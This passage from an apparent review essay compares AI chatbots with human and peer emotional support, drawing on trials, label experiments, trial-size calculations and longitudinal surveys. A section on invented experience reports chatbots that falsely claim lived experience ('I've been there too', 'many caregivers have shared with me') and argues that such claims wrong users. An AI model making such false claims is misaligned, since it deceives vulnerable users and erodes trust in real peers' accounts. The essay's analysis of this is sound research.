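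Experiments with single messages favour AI even more. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 people, who weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each message. Participants found the AI messages more supportive for situations that cause anger or fear, such as being passed over for promotion, and found AI and human messages equally supportive for sad situations. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing exercise, helped most, whether a person or an AI made them. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people felt more heard after reading AI replies about verbal harassment than after reading replies from human experts (SMD 0.82) or non-experts (0.66).

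Supporters can offer more than messages, however. Sarah Walker, one of the researchers on the Manchester studies, pointed out that people who suggest a walk often come along, a kind of help that none of these experiments could measure.

The short trials and Li's trial disagree less than they appear to. The short ones measured how people felt within minutes, and Li's students also felt better within minutes of talking to Sam. The human advantage was in loneliness, after two weeks of contact with the same person. Strangers can't get to know each other in a five-minute chat, so the short trials lacked most of what may have helped Li's students. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has varied the length of contact while comparing an AI with a human.

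### Peers by status

| Trial | Human supporter | What participants knew | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Randomly paired first-term student | Human or AI | 2 weeks | Human better for loneliness, about equal for negative mood |
| *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* | Trained student counsellor | Told that all were AI | 4 weeks | Similar anxiety at the end, human rated more helpful |
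| De Freitas and colleagues | Online stranger | Human or AI | 15 minutes | About equal for loneliness |
| Shi and colleagues | Online stranger asked to listen | Human or AI | 5 minutes | AI better for people who had chosen it |

None of these teams recruited supporters for their lived experience. The Guangzhou counsellors were close to their clients in age and mostly in occupation, so they were peers by status. Some of them may have had anxiety themselves, but the team chose them for their skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, and they couldn't have talked about their own anxiety without breaking their disguise.

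Li's students are a less clear case because they were all going through the same upheaval. But the team paired them at random, without asking whether either was lonely, and neither had got through the upheaval yet. A peer support worker can offer an example of recovery only because they have recovered. Li's 9% against 2% is therefore best read as B minus C, perhaps including a little of the value of shared experience.

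These trials don't measure the value of shared experience itself. The meaning of a finding such as "AI matched peer support" or "peers beat AI" depends on which kind of peer the trial used. If the peer was a random student, a win for the chatbot doesn't show that it can replace someone who has recovered from psychosis, and a loss doesn't show that lived experience matters.

### The trial that is missing

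A trial that measures both differences at once needs three groups. Suppose it recruits people who have recently been treated for depression and gives each of them 12 weeks of support by text from one of these:

- a person who has had depression and recovered
- a person who has never had depression but is otherwise similar
- a chatbot that says it is an AI

The two kinds of human supporter should have the same training, supervision, hours and pay, and be alike in age, sex and background. Supporters who have had depression could talk about it when it seemed useful. Those who haven't could share anything true about their own lives, so that the trial doesn't compare open people with guarded ones. The chatbot would never claim lived experience. When recruiting supporters without a history of depression, the team would have to ask about it in confidence, because many people who have had depression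 don't mention it.

To test shared experience, a trial would have to tell participants what kind of supporter they had. The Guangzhou trial's disguise is a good way to test whether human replies are better, but a supporter posing as an AI has to leave out their own experience. If they wrote "I was off work for a year as well", they would either give themselves away or seem to be a chatbot inventing a past. Telling participants does mean that the result includes their feelings about machines, which can be strong. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), for instance, people felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI.

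The results from Shi and colleagues suggest asking people which supporter they would prefer before assigning them, and balancing the groups on the answer. Otherwise, a trial that recruits AI enthusiasts could reach a different conclusion from one that recruits sceptics. Researchers should also use the same version of the chatbot throughout the trial and ask everyone about their use of other chatbots. According to Shi and colleagues, about a quarter of people already report using AI for emotional support, so some people assigned a human supporter would also be getting support from AI.

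The outcomes should include personal recovery, depression on the PHQ-9 and loneliness, measured when the support ends and again six months later, because a chatbot's effect on mood may not last as long as a friendship.

**How many people.** Suppose the trial is to show that the chatbot is non-inferior to a human supporter, with a margin of 0.2 SMD. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

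The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance that the trial passes a chatbot that is worse by the whole margin. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if there is no difference. The formula includes the 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain. Because it divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. If 20% drop out, the team has to recruit about 490 per group, or roughly 1,470 in all.

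By the same formula, the existing trials could establish little. With 30 people per group, as in Guangzhou, the smallest margin a trial could test with the same power is 0.72 standard deviations. With about 100 per group, as in Li's trial, it is 0.4. The Guangzhou team calculated that they needed 75 people in total, enough to look for a fairly large effect but not to show that two treatments are about equally good.

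With 393 people in each group, a trial would also have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 between supporters with and without lived experience, at the usual two-sided 5% level. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out a benefit of shared experience much above 0.14. But if the true benefit were 0.1, the trial would have only about a 29% chance of detecting it.

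A non-inferiority margin of 0.2 is too wide for the chatbot. In the reviews, adding a peer supporter to usual care improves personal recovery by only 0.15 to 0.24. A chatbot with no effect could therefore fall short of a peer by only 0.2, so a non-inferiority result could mean that the chatbot kept all of the benefit of peer support or almost none of it.

One remedy is to halve the margin to 0.1, which would raise each group to about 1,570 people before dropout. A cheaper one is to add a fourth group that gets only usual care. The trial could then check whether the human supporters did better than usual care, which is necessary for a meaningful comparison, and whether the chatbot did too. In Guangzhou, neither the AI nor the counsellors passed this test in the main analysis, so even identical results would have been hard to interpret.

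Differences between human supporters also add uncertainty. If each one supports ten people, those ten will tend to do slightly better or worse together, depending on how good their supporter is. If 2% of the variation in outcomes comes from these differences, the two human groups need 18% more people, or about 580 recruits each.

With usual care as a fourth group, the trial would recruit about 2,140 people and need around 116 supporters, half of whom had recovered from depression. It would be more than twice the size of the Kai trial and more than three times the size of UPSIDES. A national health service or a large charity should be able to find the participants, but it may be harder to find 58 supporters who have never been depressed, resemble the peers in other ways and will do the same job for the same pay.

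## Knowing the supporter is a machine, and chatbots that claim experience they lack

Most trials that compare AI with human supporters can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. Researchers can separate the two by telling some readers that a human wrote a message and others that an AI wrote the same message. Any difference in the ratings then comes from what readers were told or from chance.

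### The same words with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave each of them a reply written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They labelled each reply as human or AI, correctly for some participants and incorrectly for others. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. When the labels were correct, these effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both.

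*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human had written their reply found it more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative feelings. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed caring about the person and sharing their emotions. This is a problem for a chatbot that imitates a peer, because sharing the person's feelings is the most distinctive part of what peers offer.

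Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used relationship advice, half of it by people and half by GPT-4. They chose the 100 texts that earlier readers had thought most likely to be human. New readers then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they would be with the advice and whether its author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". The second rating comes close to measuring apparent lived experience. These are the averages from the first experiment, with 641 people:

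| Rating | True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Quality of the advice | GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Apparent shared experience | Human | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Apparent shared experience | GPT-4 | 3.34 | 3.23 |

Readers rated GPT-4's advice as better whichever author was on the label (SMD 0.41), but it had no advantage on shared experience. If we compare only correctly labelled advice, as an honest service would provide, GPT-4 is 0.27 points ahead on quality and the humans are 0.23 points ahead on shared experience.

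The label made no significant difference in that experiment, so Festor and colleagues doubt that people are as biased against AI as earlier studies suggested. But the average was worse under the AI label in every comparison, and the team set a strict threshold for significance. In their second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon. The AI label lowered ratings of quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of shared experience by 0.21. A small negative effect of the AI label fits both experiments better than no effect.

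*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found a penalty of about the same size. Readers rated advice 0.27 lower for empathy and 0.28 lower for reliability when it was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no higher than the AI's. Rubin and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings when they merely suspected that a human had used AI. A peer support worker who drafts messages with a chatbot may therefore lose some of the trust that comes with being a person.

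The label seems to matter more when people see human and AI replies side by side. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. In one, the human replies came from five volunteers on a Toronto crisis line. Readers who didn't know who had written each reply rated the AI 0.83 points more compassionate on a five-point scale. Among readers who did know, the AI's lead was 0.38 points. Its lead over five untrained writers, whom the team had picked for their empathy, shrank from 0.65 to 0.27 when readers knew who had written the replies.

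The readers in that study were not in distress, and the crisis volunteers had trained to help by telephone, not in writing. The topic also matters. In *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (2024), 622 young people compared unlabelled replies from an AI, a therapist, an adult mentor and a peer. They preferred the AI's replies on relationships, self-expression and physical health, and the mentor's on suicidal thoughts. They did not prefer the peer's replies on any topic, but they could judge them only by their wording because they didn't know a peer had written them.

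*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes the same two opposing effects. Knowing that a person wrote the words (B − B*) raises ratings of short written replies by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations when each reader sees only one label. The difference due to the words themselves (B* − C) is about −0.4 to −0.7, because readers rate the AI's words higher. With honest labels, a stranger's written reply does no better than an AI's and often does slightly worse.

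These figures come from ratings of text, and in Li's trial the chatbot with the more empathic messages did less to reduce loneliness. They also don't measure A, the benefit from someone who shares the experience, because the labels were only "human" or "AI". Adding a third label, such as "a person who has been through this", would be an easy way to test how much readers value shared experience when the words stay the same.

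### Choosing a human anyway

People may choose a human's empathy even if they rate an AI's words higher when they know the source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, which covers four studies with 691 people. In three of them, participants imagined an event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and chose between a human reply and an AI one. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives. The human and AI labels were always true.

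Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher. The gap was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies, about 0.2 when the team used human replies selected for quality, and just under 0.3 when participants had described their own experiences. These gaps may overstate the AI's advantage, because participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen. Shi and colleagues found that AI did better mainly among people who had asked for it. The AI had no reliable lead over good human replies in how connected participants felt to the writer or how authentic they found the reply.

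One explanation for the preference is that people value the time and effort a human puts into listening. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this, since people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, especially if the writer was human. But they also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by how full and careful the reply was, or answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, people can attribute human qualities to a reply even when they know a machine wrote it.

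The preference could also be a prejudice that fades as people get used to AI. Inzlicht and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling validated and understood, and that more people might flourish if AI helped them feel heard. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024) adds that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doesn't recognise it, and therapy doesn't become worthless because some people distrust psychologists. So a lower rating for a message labelled as AI doesn't prove that the message does less good.

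This argument is persuasive for simple comfort, since "That sounds exhausting" is equally apt from a person or a machine. It is less persuasive for a peer's story, because the listener uses the story as evidence. The man on the carers' forum wrote that his guilt had taken months to ease. This gives the woman a reason to think hers may ease too, but only if he really felt guilty and got over it. If a machine made the story up, she would be right to disregard it, and doing so would not be prejudice.

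AI may also be weaker at stories than at advice. Festor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which readers found stories by humans more empathic than stories by LLMs, regardless of who they thought had written them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton explains AI's high ratings by comparing an LLM's reply to the average of many people's guesses, which is usually better than most of the individual guesses. This may also help explain the weaker stories. An average of thousands of consoling messages would keep what they have in common and lose the details of one person's life, which are often the useful part of a peer's story.

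### Whether readers can tell

People can discount a machine's story only if they know that it came from a machine. Godeme, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Allies*, tested whether readers can tell this from the words alone. They showed 100 sentences of peer support to 13 professional peer supporters and nine people who work with AI. Real peer supporters had spoken 31 of the sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo had written the other 69. The model wrote from profiles of imaginary peer supporters, each with a mental health history such as post-traumatic stress disorder. The team wanted data to train software that gives feedback to peer supporters, and no client saw the generated sentences.

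The team reports an average accuracy of 43% and describes it as below chance. Mad in America's *Can You Tell If a Mental Health Message Was Written by AI?* also reported that many raters did worse than chance. The below-chance result is probably an artefact of the team's scoring, which gives 1 for a correct "definitely", 0.6 for a correct "maybe" and 0 for "I don't know". Someone who answered "maybe" every time and was right half the time would score 30%, so 43% isn't worse than guessing.

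A better measure is how often a rater would give a real sentence a more "human" rating than an artificial one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the two groups averaged 0.59 and 0.61. The raters did slightly better than chance, and the peer supporters had no advantage from doing the job themselves. Single sentences without context are hard to judge, and a whole conversation might make the difference easier to detect. Still, clients can't rely on style to recognize a machine, so they depend on the service to tell them when they are talking to one.

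### Seven kinds of story

AI-written support does well, but people find it somewhat less warm when it is labeled as AI. Anyone who runs a support chatbot will be tempted to regain that warmth in the simplest way, by letting the chatbot sound like someone who has lived through the same problem, especially since readers can't easily tell when such experience is invented.

Goel and colleagues' study of dementia carers gives an idea of what a chatbot claiming lived experience would have to imitate. The study used two online communities, one on Reddit and one run by the Alzheimer's Association, with more than 11,000 posts and 92,000 comments. The team took 500 replies from each community and sorted the personal stories in them into seven kinds. They then checked 637 answers from three LLMs for the same kinds of story.

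| Kind of story | Share of human replies | What the human carer did | What the AI models tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care navigation | 25.7% | Told how they had dealt with doctors, care homes or insurers | Suggested contacting a professional |
| Grief and emotional survival | 19.3% | Described losing someone gradually and living with it | Named the sadness |
| Advice through experience | 18.2% | Reported what they had tried and whether it worked | Offered general suggestions |
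| Shared experience | 16.0% | Described a similar situation in their own family | Claimed a similar past, wrote about carers in general or reflected the feeling back |
| Normalisation and identity repair | 6.6% | Admitted to their own guilt, anger or exhaustion | Reassured the carer that the feeling made sense |
| Boundary-setting | 5.8% | Told how they had come to accept that they needed help | Encouraged rest and asking for help |
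| Warning | 4.7% | Described a danger they had learned about the hard way | Acknowledged the danger |

Only about one reply in six told a story of shared experience, while more than a quarter were about getting through the care system. One carer, for instance, had learned to ask care homes about staffing, medication and how they handle changes in behaviour. These shares describe this sample only, and a reply could contain more than one kind of story. Still, a chatbot that adds "I've been there" to general advice copies the opening of a peer's reply and leaves out much of its substance.

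One carer warned that their family had turned off the stove, but the mother could still get it working, so they needed a stronger safety plan. When a carer worried about scams, an AI model kindly praised her instincts to protect her relative, but this doesn't help anyone prevent a scam. The model's lack of lived experience doesn't fully explain this, because a model could pass on the lesson about the stove without having lived through it. Part of the problem is vague writing, which a better model could correct.

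The word counts are consistent with this. "I", "me" and similar words made up 4.2% of the words in the human replies and 0.9% in the AI ones, a difference of 1.04 standard deviations. Words about the past were 61% rarer in the AI replies, while "you" and "your" were twice as common. The human carers wrote more about what had happened to them than the models did, and less about the person asking.

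Counting "I" doesn't measure invented experience, however, since "I'm sorry to hear that" also contains the word. The team therefore read the replies. All three models had the same request to answer like a peer. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, sometimes invented a past, writing "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini usually stayed with phrases such as "many caregivers share these feelings", and MedGemma-1.5-4b-it, a small medical model from Google, mostly reflected the carer's feelings back.

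Goel and colleagues don't report how often LLaMA did this, and they didn't ask any carers whether they noticed or minded. The models are small, and two of them date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's leading chatbots behave. Newer models may avoid such claims more reliably. They also write better, so if instructed to play a peer, they could invent a past with the detail that LLaMA's lacked.

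### What happens when a chatbot talks about itself

Goel and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which users disclosed more about themselves after a chatbot made even one disclosure about itself. People respond to each other in the same way, and in peer support this helps build trust. But a chatbot's personal experiences are invented, so users are sharing true things about themselves in response to fiction.

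Other research in their summary followed people who used AI built to seek a relationship, which simulated emotions and claimed lived experience. Users liked it at first, but over time they enjoyed it less, even as they became more attached to it and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A service that surveyed its users after a week would see only the initial enjoyment. The chatbots had several human-like features at once, though, so we can't tell from the results what effect the claims of lived experience had.

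A more precise experiment would give two groups the same chatbot, but add one sentence for one group in which the chatbot claims an invented experience. After a few weeks, the researchers would tell that group the sentence was false and measure whether the earlier conversations still felt supportive. Goel and colleagues recommend a similar evaluation of chatbots, which checks whether a reply still helps once the user knows that no experience lies behind it.

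Inventing experience may not help a chatbot much, even in the short term. In the experiments on therapists, a true history of depression barely raised people's expectations, and people already rate chatbots' replies highly.

### Does invented experience wrong the user?

Goel and colleagues object that a chatbot with an invented past "borrows the authority of peer support" without having earned it. Their objection can be set out as an argument with three premises:

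1. When a chatbot writes "I've been there too", it asserts something false.
2. The user relies on the assertion, for example by confiding more or by giving the advice more weight.
3. The trust that makes them do so was earned by other people, who really had been there.

The conclusion is that invented experience wrongs the user, even if it comforts them.

Knowing that a machine wrote something doesn't settle how people respond to it. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, readers who believed that an AI had written the advice gave its author an average of 3.08 out of 5 for seeming to have had similar emotions or situations. This is about the middle of the scale, where one might have expected a score near the bottom. The rating may reflect only how the text sounded, so it doesn't prove that anyone believed in the AI's past. But it is hard to reconcile with an objection someone might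 make to the first premise, that everybody knows a chatbot has had no such experience and so reads "I've been there too" like the verse in a greetings card, not as a report.

The greetings-card defence has another problem. If nobody believes the chatbot's claim, it is hard to see what it adds to "many carers feel this", and if some people do believe it, it deceives them. People can be moved by things they don't believe, as they are by novels, and this is the defender's best answer. But readers know that novels are fiction, and a chatbot could likewise say that its story is made up.

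The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Users confide more in a chatbot that discloses something about itself, but the therapist experiments suggest that a shared history adds little to how expert someone seems. The premise can still hold without a large average effect, as long as some people act on what the chatbot tells them about its past. The woman might move her mother into a home partly because a chatbot wrote that it had done the same and never regretted it. The stakes would be higher if it told a man with psychosis that it had stopped taking its tablets and felt fine.

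The third premise supports the conclusion differently than it seems to. If a chatbot benefits from trust that real carers earned, it wrongs the carers, much as someone who poses as a war veteran wrongs real veterans even when the audience enjoys the talk. Users are affected less directly. People give weight to "I've been there" because those who say it usually have. If chatbots write it often enough, the woman has a reason to doubt the man on the forum too. So the first two premises explain why invented experience wrongs the person in the conversation, and the third explains why the damage spreads to people who never used the chatbot.

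A lonely person's need for comfort at two in the morning would be a better reason for a chatbot to claim experience it lacks if honesty made its support much less effective. In the label experiments, the honest label lowers scores by a few tenths of a standard deviation, and the AI's replies still do at least as well as a stranger's. A chatbot can also comfort people without saying anything false. Somebody who has no one else to talk to might gain more from the pretence than the participants in these experiments did, but would also be hurt most by finding out.

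An organisation that instructs a model to answer as a peer can foresee that the model may claim lived experience it lacks. The organisation is responsible for that claim, as it would be for a false sentence in a leaflet, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

### Role-play and disclosed personas

The argument also has to work in less obvious cases. Suppose a man wants to practise telling his brother that he has started drinking again. He asks a chatbot to play the brother, who has been sober for ten years, and in that role it describes its first Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. The description is false, but the chatbot isn't asserting it, because the man set up the pretence and knows it is one. The argument's first premise therefore fails, and nobody is wronged.

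The pretence lasts only as long as the man wants it to. If he asks in earnest whether the first year is that hard, he is no longer talking to his imaginary brother, and an answer in character would deceive him. A request such as "talk to me like someone who's been through it" is more ambiguous, because he might want a certain tone or be hoping to talk to a person who has been sober. The chatbot can use that tone and mention that it hasn't been through it.

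Permission for a chatbot to pose as a peer also has to come from the user. In Goel and colleagues' study, the researchers told the models to answer as peers, but the carers who wrote the posts hadn't asked for this. When a charity instructs its chatbot to do the same, its users haven't agreed to any pretence.

A disclosed persona falls between the two. Imagine a chatbot that introduces itself as "Maya, an AI companion" and a week later writes about looking after her mother. People lose track of notices like that introduction, though the company could argue that it told the truth at the start. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, 103 of 616 people failed the check on what they had been told, even though the label was on every page and the experiment took about 11 minutes. A single notice at the start of a months-long relationship is likely to do worse.

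Even users who remember the notice have to reconcile it with the statement about the mother, and in a bad moment they may respond to that statement instead. A chatbot can have a name and a friendly manner without an invented past, which adds little except a risk of deception. Maya is acceptable as a character in a story the user chose to enter, but not as a supporter.

Several AI characters can create a similar impression without any of them inventing a past. *From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an app called Duxiang, where users post their thoughts and several AI characters reply as friends would. In three experiments, people found support from a group of AI agents more effective than support from one, because they felt more connected to the group. The size of the group made little difference.

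Human groups are persuasive partly because several people are harder to dismiss than one. If five carers independently think the woman did the right thing, that is better evidence than one carer's opinion. Agreement among five characters that run on the same model is closer to one opinion written five times. There is nothing wrong with a user finding the group comforting if they know how it works, but they shouldn't treat its agreement as five separate judgements.

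### "Many carers feel this" and real people's stories

"Many carers feel guilty after a move like this" is true and doesn't imply that the chatbot has a past, so the argument doesn't count against it. Goel and colleagues recommend phrases of this kind and contrast them with "many caregivers have shared with me", which some of the models wrote. That phrase implies that many carers have confided in the chatbot, when it has usually learned from text and remembers nothing of other people's conversations.

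The acceptable version has a weakness too, because a model can easily put "many people" in front of almost anything, including rare feelings and dangerous decisions. A person considering stopping their medication could take "many people feel better without it" as permission. Such a sentence is honest only if there are good grounds for it, and a chatbot that names its source lets the reader check. The forum replies that Goel and colleagues collected would be a reasonable source for statements about guilt over care homes.

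The most promising case is a chatbot that passes on a real person's account with that person's consent. It could tell the woman that a carer named Tom moved his mother into a home two years ago, then show her what he wrote about the months that followed. She relies on something that happened, and Tom gets the trust he earned. Goel and colleagues propose that AI help carers find and contribute true stories rather than make up its own.

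It could still go wrong. The models in their study tended to turn particular experiences into general advice, so a chatbot that retold Tom's story in its own words might lose the details that made it useful. Showing his words unchanged would be safer. A chatbot could also mislead with true stories by always picking the hopeful ones, and leave her unprepared if her own guilt doesn't fade.

Consent is the third difficulty. People who post on a public forum haven't agreed to appear in a charity's chatbot, and a story about a mother with dementia is partly the mother's. The study used public posts without contacting the writers, and paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy. That is reasonable for research, but a service would need to ask Tom, tell him where his words will appear and let him withdraw them later. It could also ask whether he would be willing to hear from carers who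 have read his story. If he agreed, the chatbot could put the woman in touch with him.

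## Whether AI support replaces human support in practice or adds to it

A chatbot adds to a carer's human support if it puts her in touch with another carer, and reduces it if she tells the chatbot everything at night and stops using her carers' forum. Nobody has counted how often each happens. Surveys show who uses AI for support and the reasons they give, and a few longer studies track users' contact with other people.

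### Who uses AI for support

Among adults, use is common but mostly occasional. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a product designed for companionship.

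Many people who get emotional support from AI may never have decided to look for it there. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that such support usually arises by accident, for example when someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague and ends up describing the quarrel. They cite AI company reports that about 3% of conversations with general assistants involve emotional support. If they are right, AI could displace human support without people noticing, because someone who never chose a chatbot over a friend may not realise that they now confide in the friend less.

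Estimates of how many young people use AI chatbots for emotional or mental health support range from under 3% to about 25%. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). In the United States, 19.2% of adolescents use them when they feel sad, nervous or stressed, and most don't tell their parents (HealthDay, *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*). A University of Bath study found that about one in four students turn to chatbots for mental health help (Times Higher Education, 2026, *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help*).

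The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A fifteen-year-old who told ChatGPT about an argument with a friend might say yes when asked about using chatbots when stressed, but no when asked about using them for mental health support. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most young people say they use chatbots both for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. The surveys also covered different ages and countries, so the low English figure doesn't show that English teenagers are unusually wary of AI.

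*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people in England. In the Bath study, students with the lowest well-being were also more likely to rely on the tools. People who use AI for support therefore tend to be worse off before they start, so a simple comparison of users with non-users will make the chatbots look harmful even if they do no harm.

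### Why they turn to it

People with serious problems turn to AI partly because of cost and waiting lists, the usual explanation, but other reasons were more common in the most detailed survey of this group. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Just over half had also had suicidal thoughts in that year. Participants could choose more than one reason.

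| Reason for turning to AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

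Worry about judgement or misunderstanding was also among the top reasons. Asked for their single most important reason, 49.0% of participants gave one about relationships with other people, and 18.8% gave a barrier such as cost or waiting. Most participants (71.3%) were already seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional help.

Everyone in the sample had already used AI for support, so the results don't show how common such use is, and they leave out people who took the same fears to a friend. Human support can also be unavailable when it's needed, since a weekly therapy session doesn't help much at midnight between appointments. Still, many participants had someone to talk to but kept quiet to protect that person, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use chatbots only because no human is available.

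One participant, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared that nobody would look after him if confiding in a professional led to a hospital admission. A chatbot could listen to such a person without that risk, and so could another carer on a forum, because neither has the power to admit anyone.

Another participant felt that other people would expect them to be useful in return for emotional support. In the interviews on peer support, people gained self-worth from giving something back, but the expectation of doing so may keep exhausted people away. Like a chatbot, a paid peer support worker has an advantage over a friend here, because listening is the worker's job.

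The fear of judgement seems to be partly mistaken. Shi and colleagues asked people who were about to discuss an emotional event how judgemental they expected a human stranger and an AI to be. On average, they expected the stranger to be more judgemental by 0.71 standard deviations. But those who then talked to a stranger for five minutes found the stranger about one standard deviation less judgemental than they had expected. The strangers had been told to be supportive, and a real friend or relative may well judge. Even so, someone who only ever tells a chatbot about the things they are ashamed of has no chance to find out that people are less judgemental than they feared.

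### Whether users lose contact with people

In the English survey, nearly all the students who used chatbots for mental health support also got help from friends, family or services. Chatbots seem to have added to that help rather than replaced it, but a one-time survey can't show whether the students used to get more human help. Researchers have to follow people over time to find that out.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, and 26% to 30% were using chatbots for social purposes at any one time. People who felt more emotionally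 isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. When their use rose, they tended to feel more isolated four months later.

One would expect this pattern if chatbots replaced better company, but it appeared only on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. Dunn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so it changes slowly. The result for the single question may also be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. A third factor, such as a long illness, could also make someone both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot.

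In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

The team measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the figures would look the same if someone had turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. The link between chatbot use and well-being through lost contact is also very small. A difference of one standard deviation in chatbot use went with a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being, a tenth of what researchers usually call a small effect. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, though most of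 them had left the recruitment site altogether.

A related Stanford study found lower well-being among companion users who had small social networks and went to the AI for emotional support. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that the AI is a cause, but the link could equally arise because unhappy people with few friends have more reason to seek comfort from a chatbot.

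Human conversation was also declining before any of these products existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings in which the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a 28% drop overall. A fall in human contact while chatbots spread is therefore weak evidence that chatbots caused it.

### What the randomised trials found

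Lonely people's choice to use chatbots can bias comparisons between users and non-users. Random assignment removes this bias, but only for whatever the researchers assigned. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 US adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

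That result is mildly reassuring about displacement, at least at ten minutes a day. But that leaves plenty of time for friends, and with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. People with a stronger wish for company tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. This second result is a correlation, because the team didn't assign anyone to see the chatbot as human.

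Two larger trials lasted four weeks but had no comparison group without AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use of it.

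People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. They were not randomly assigned an amount of use, so this does not show that heavier use caused the worse results. Lonelier people may have written to it more.

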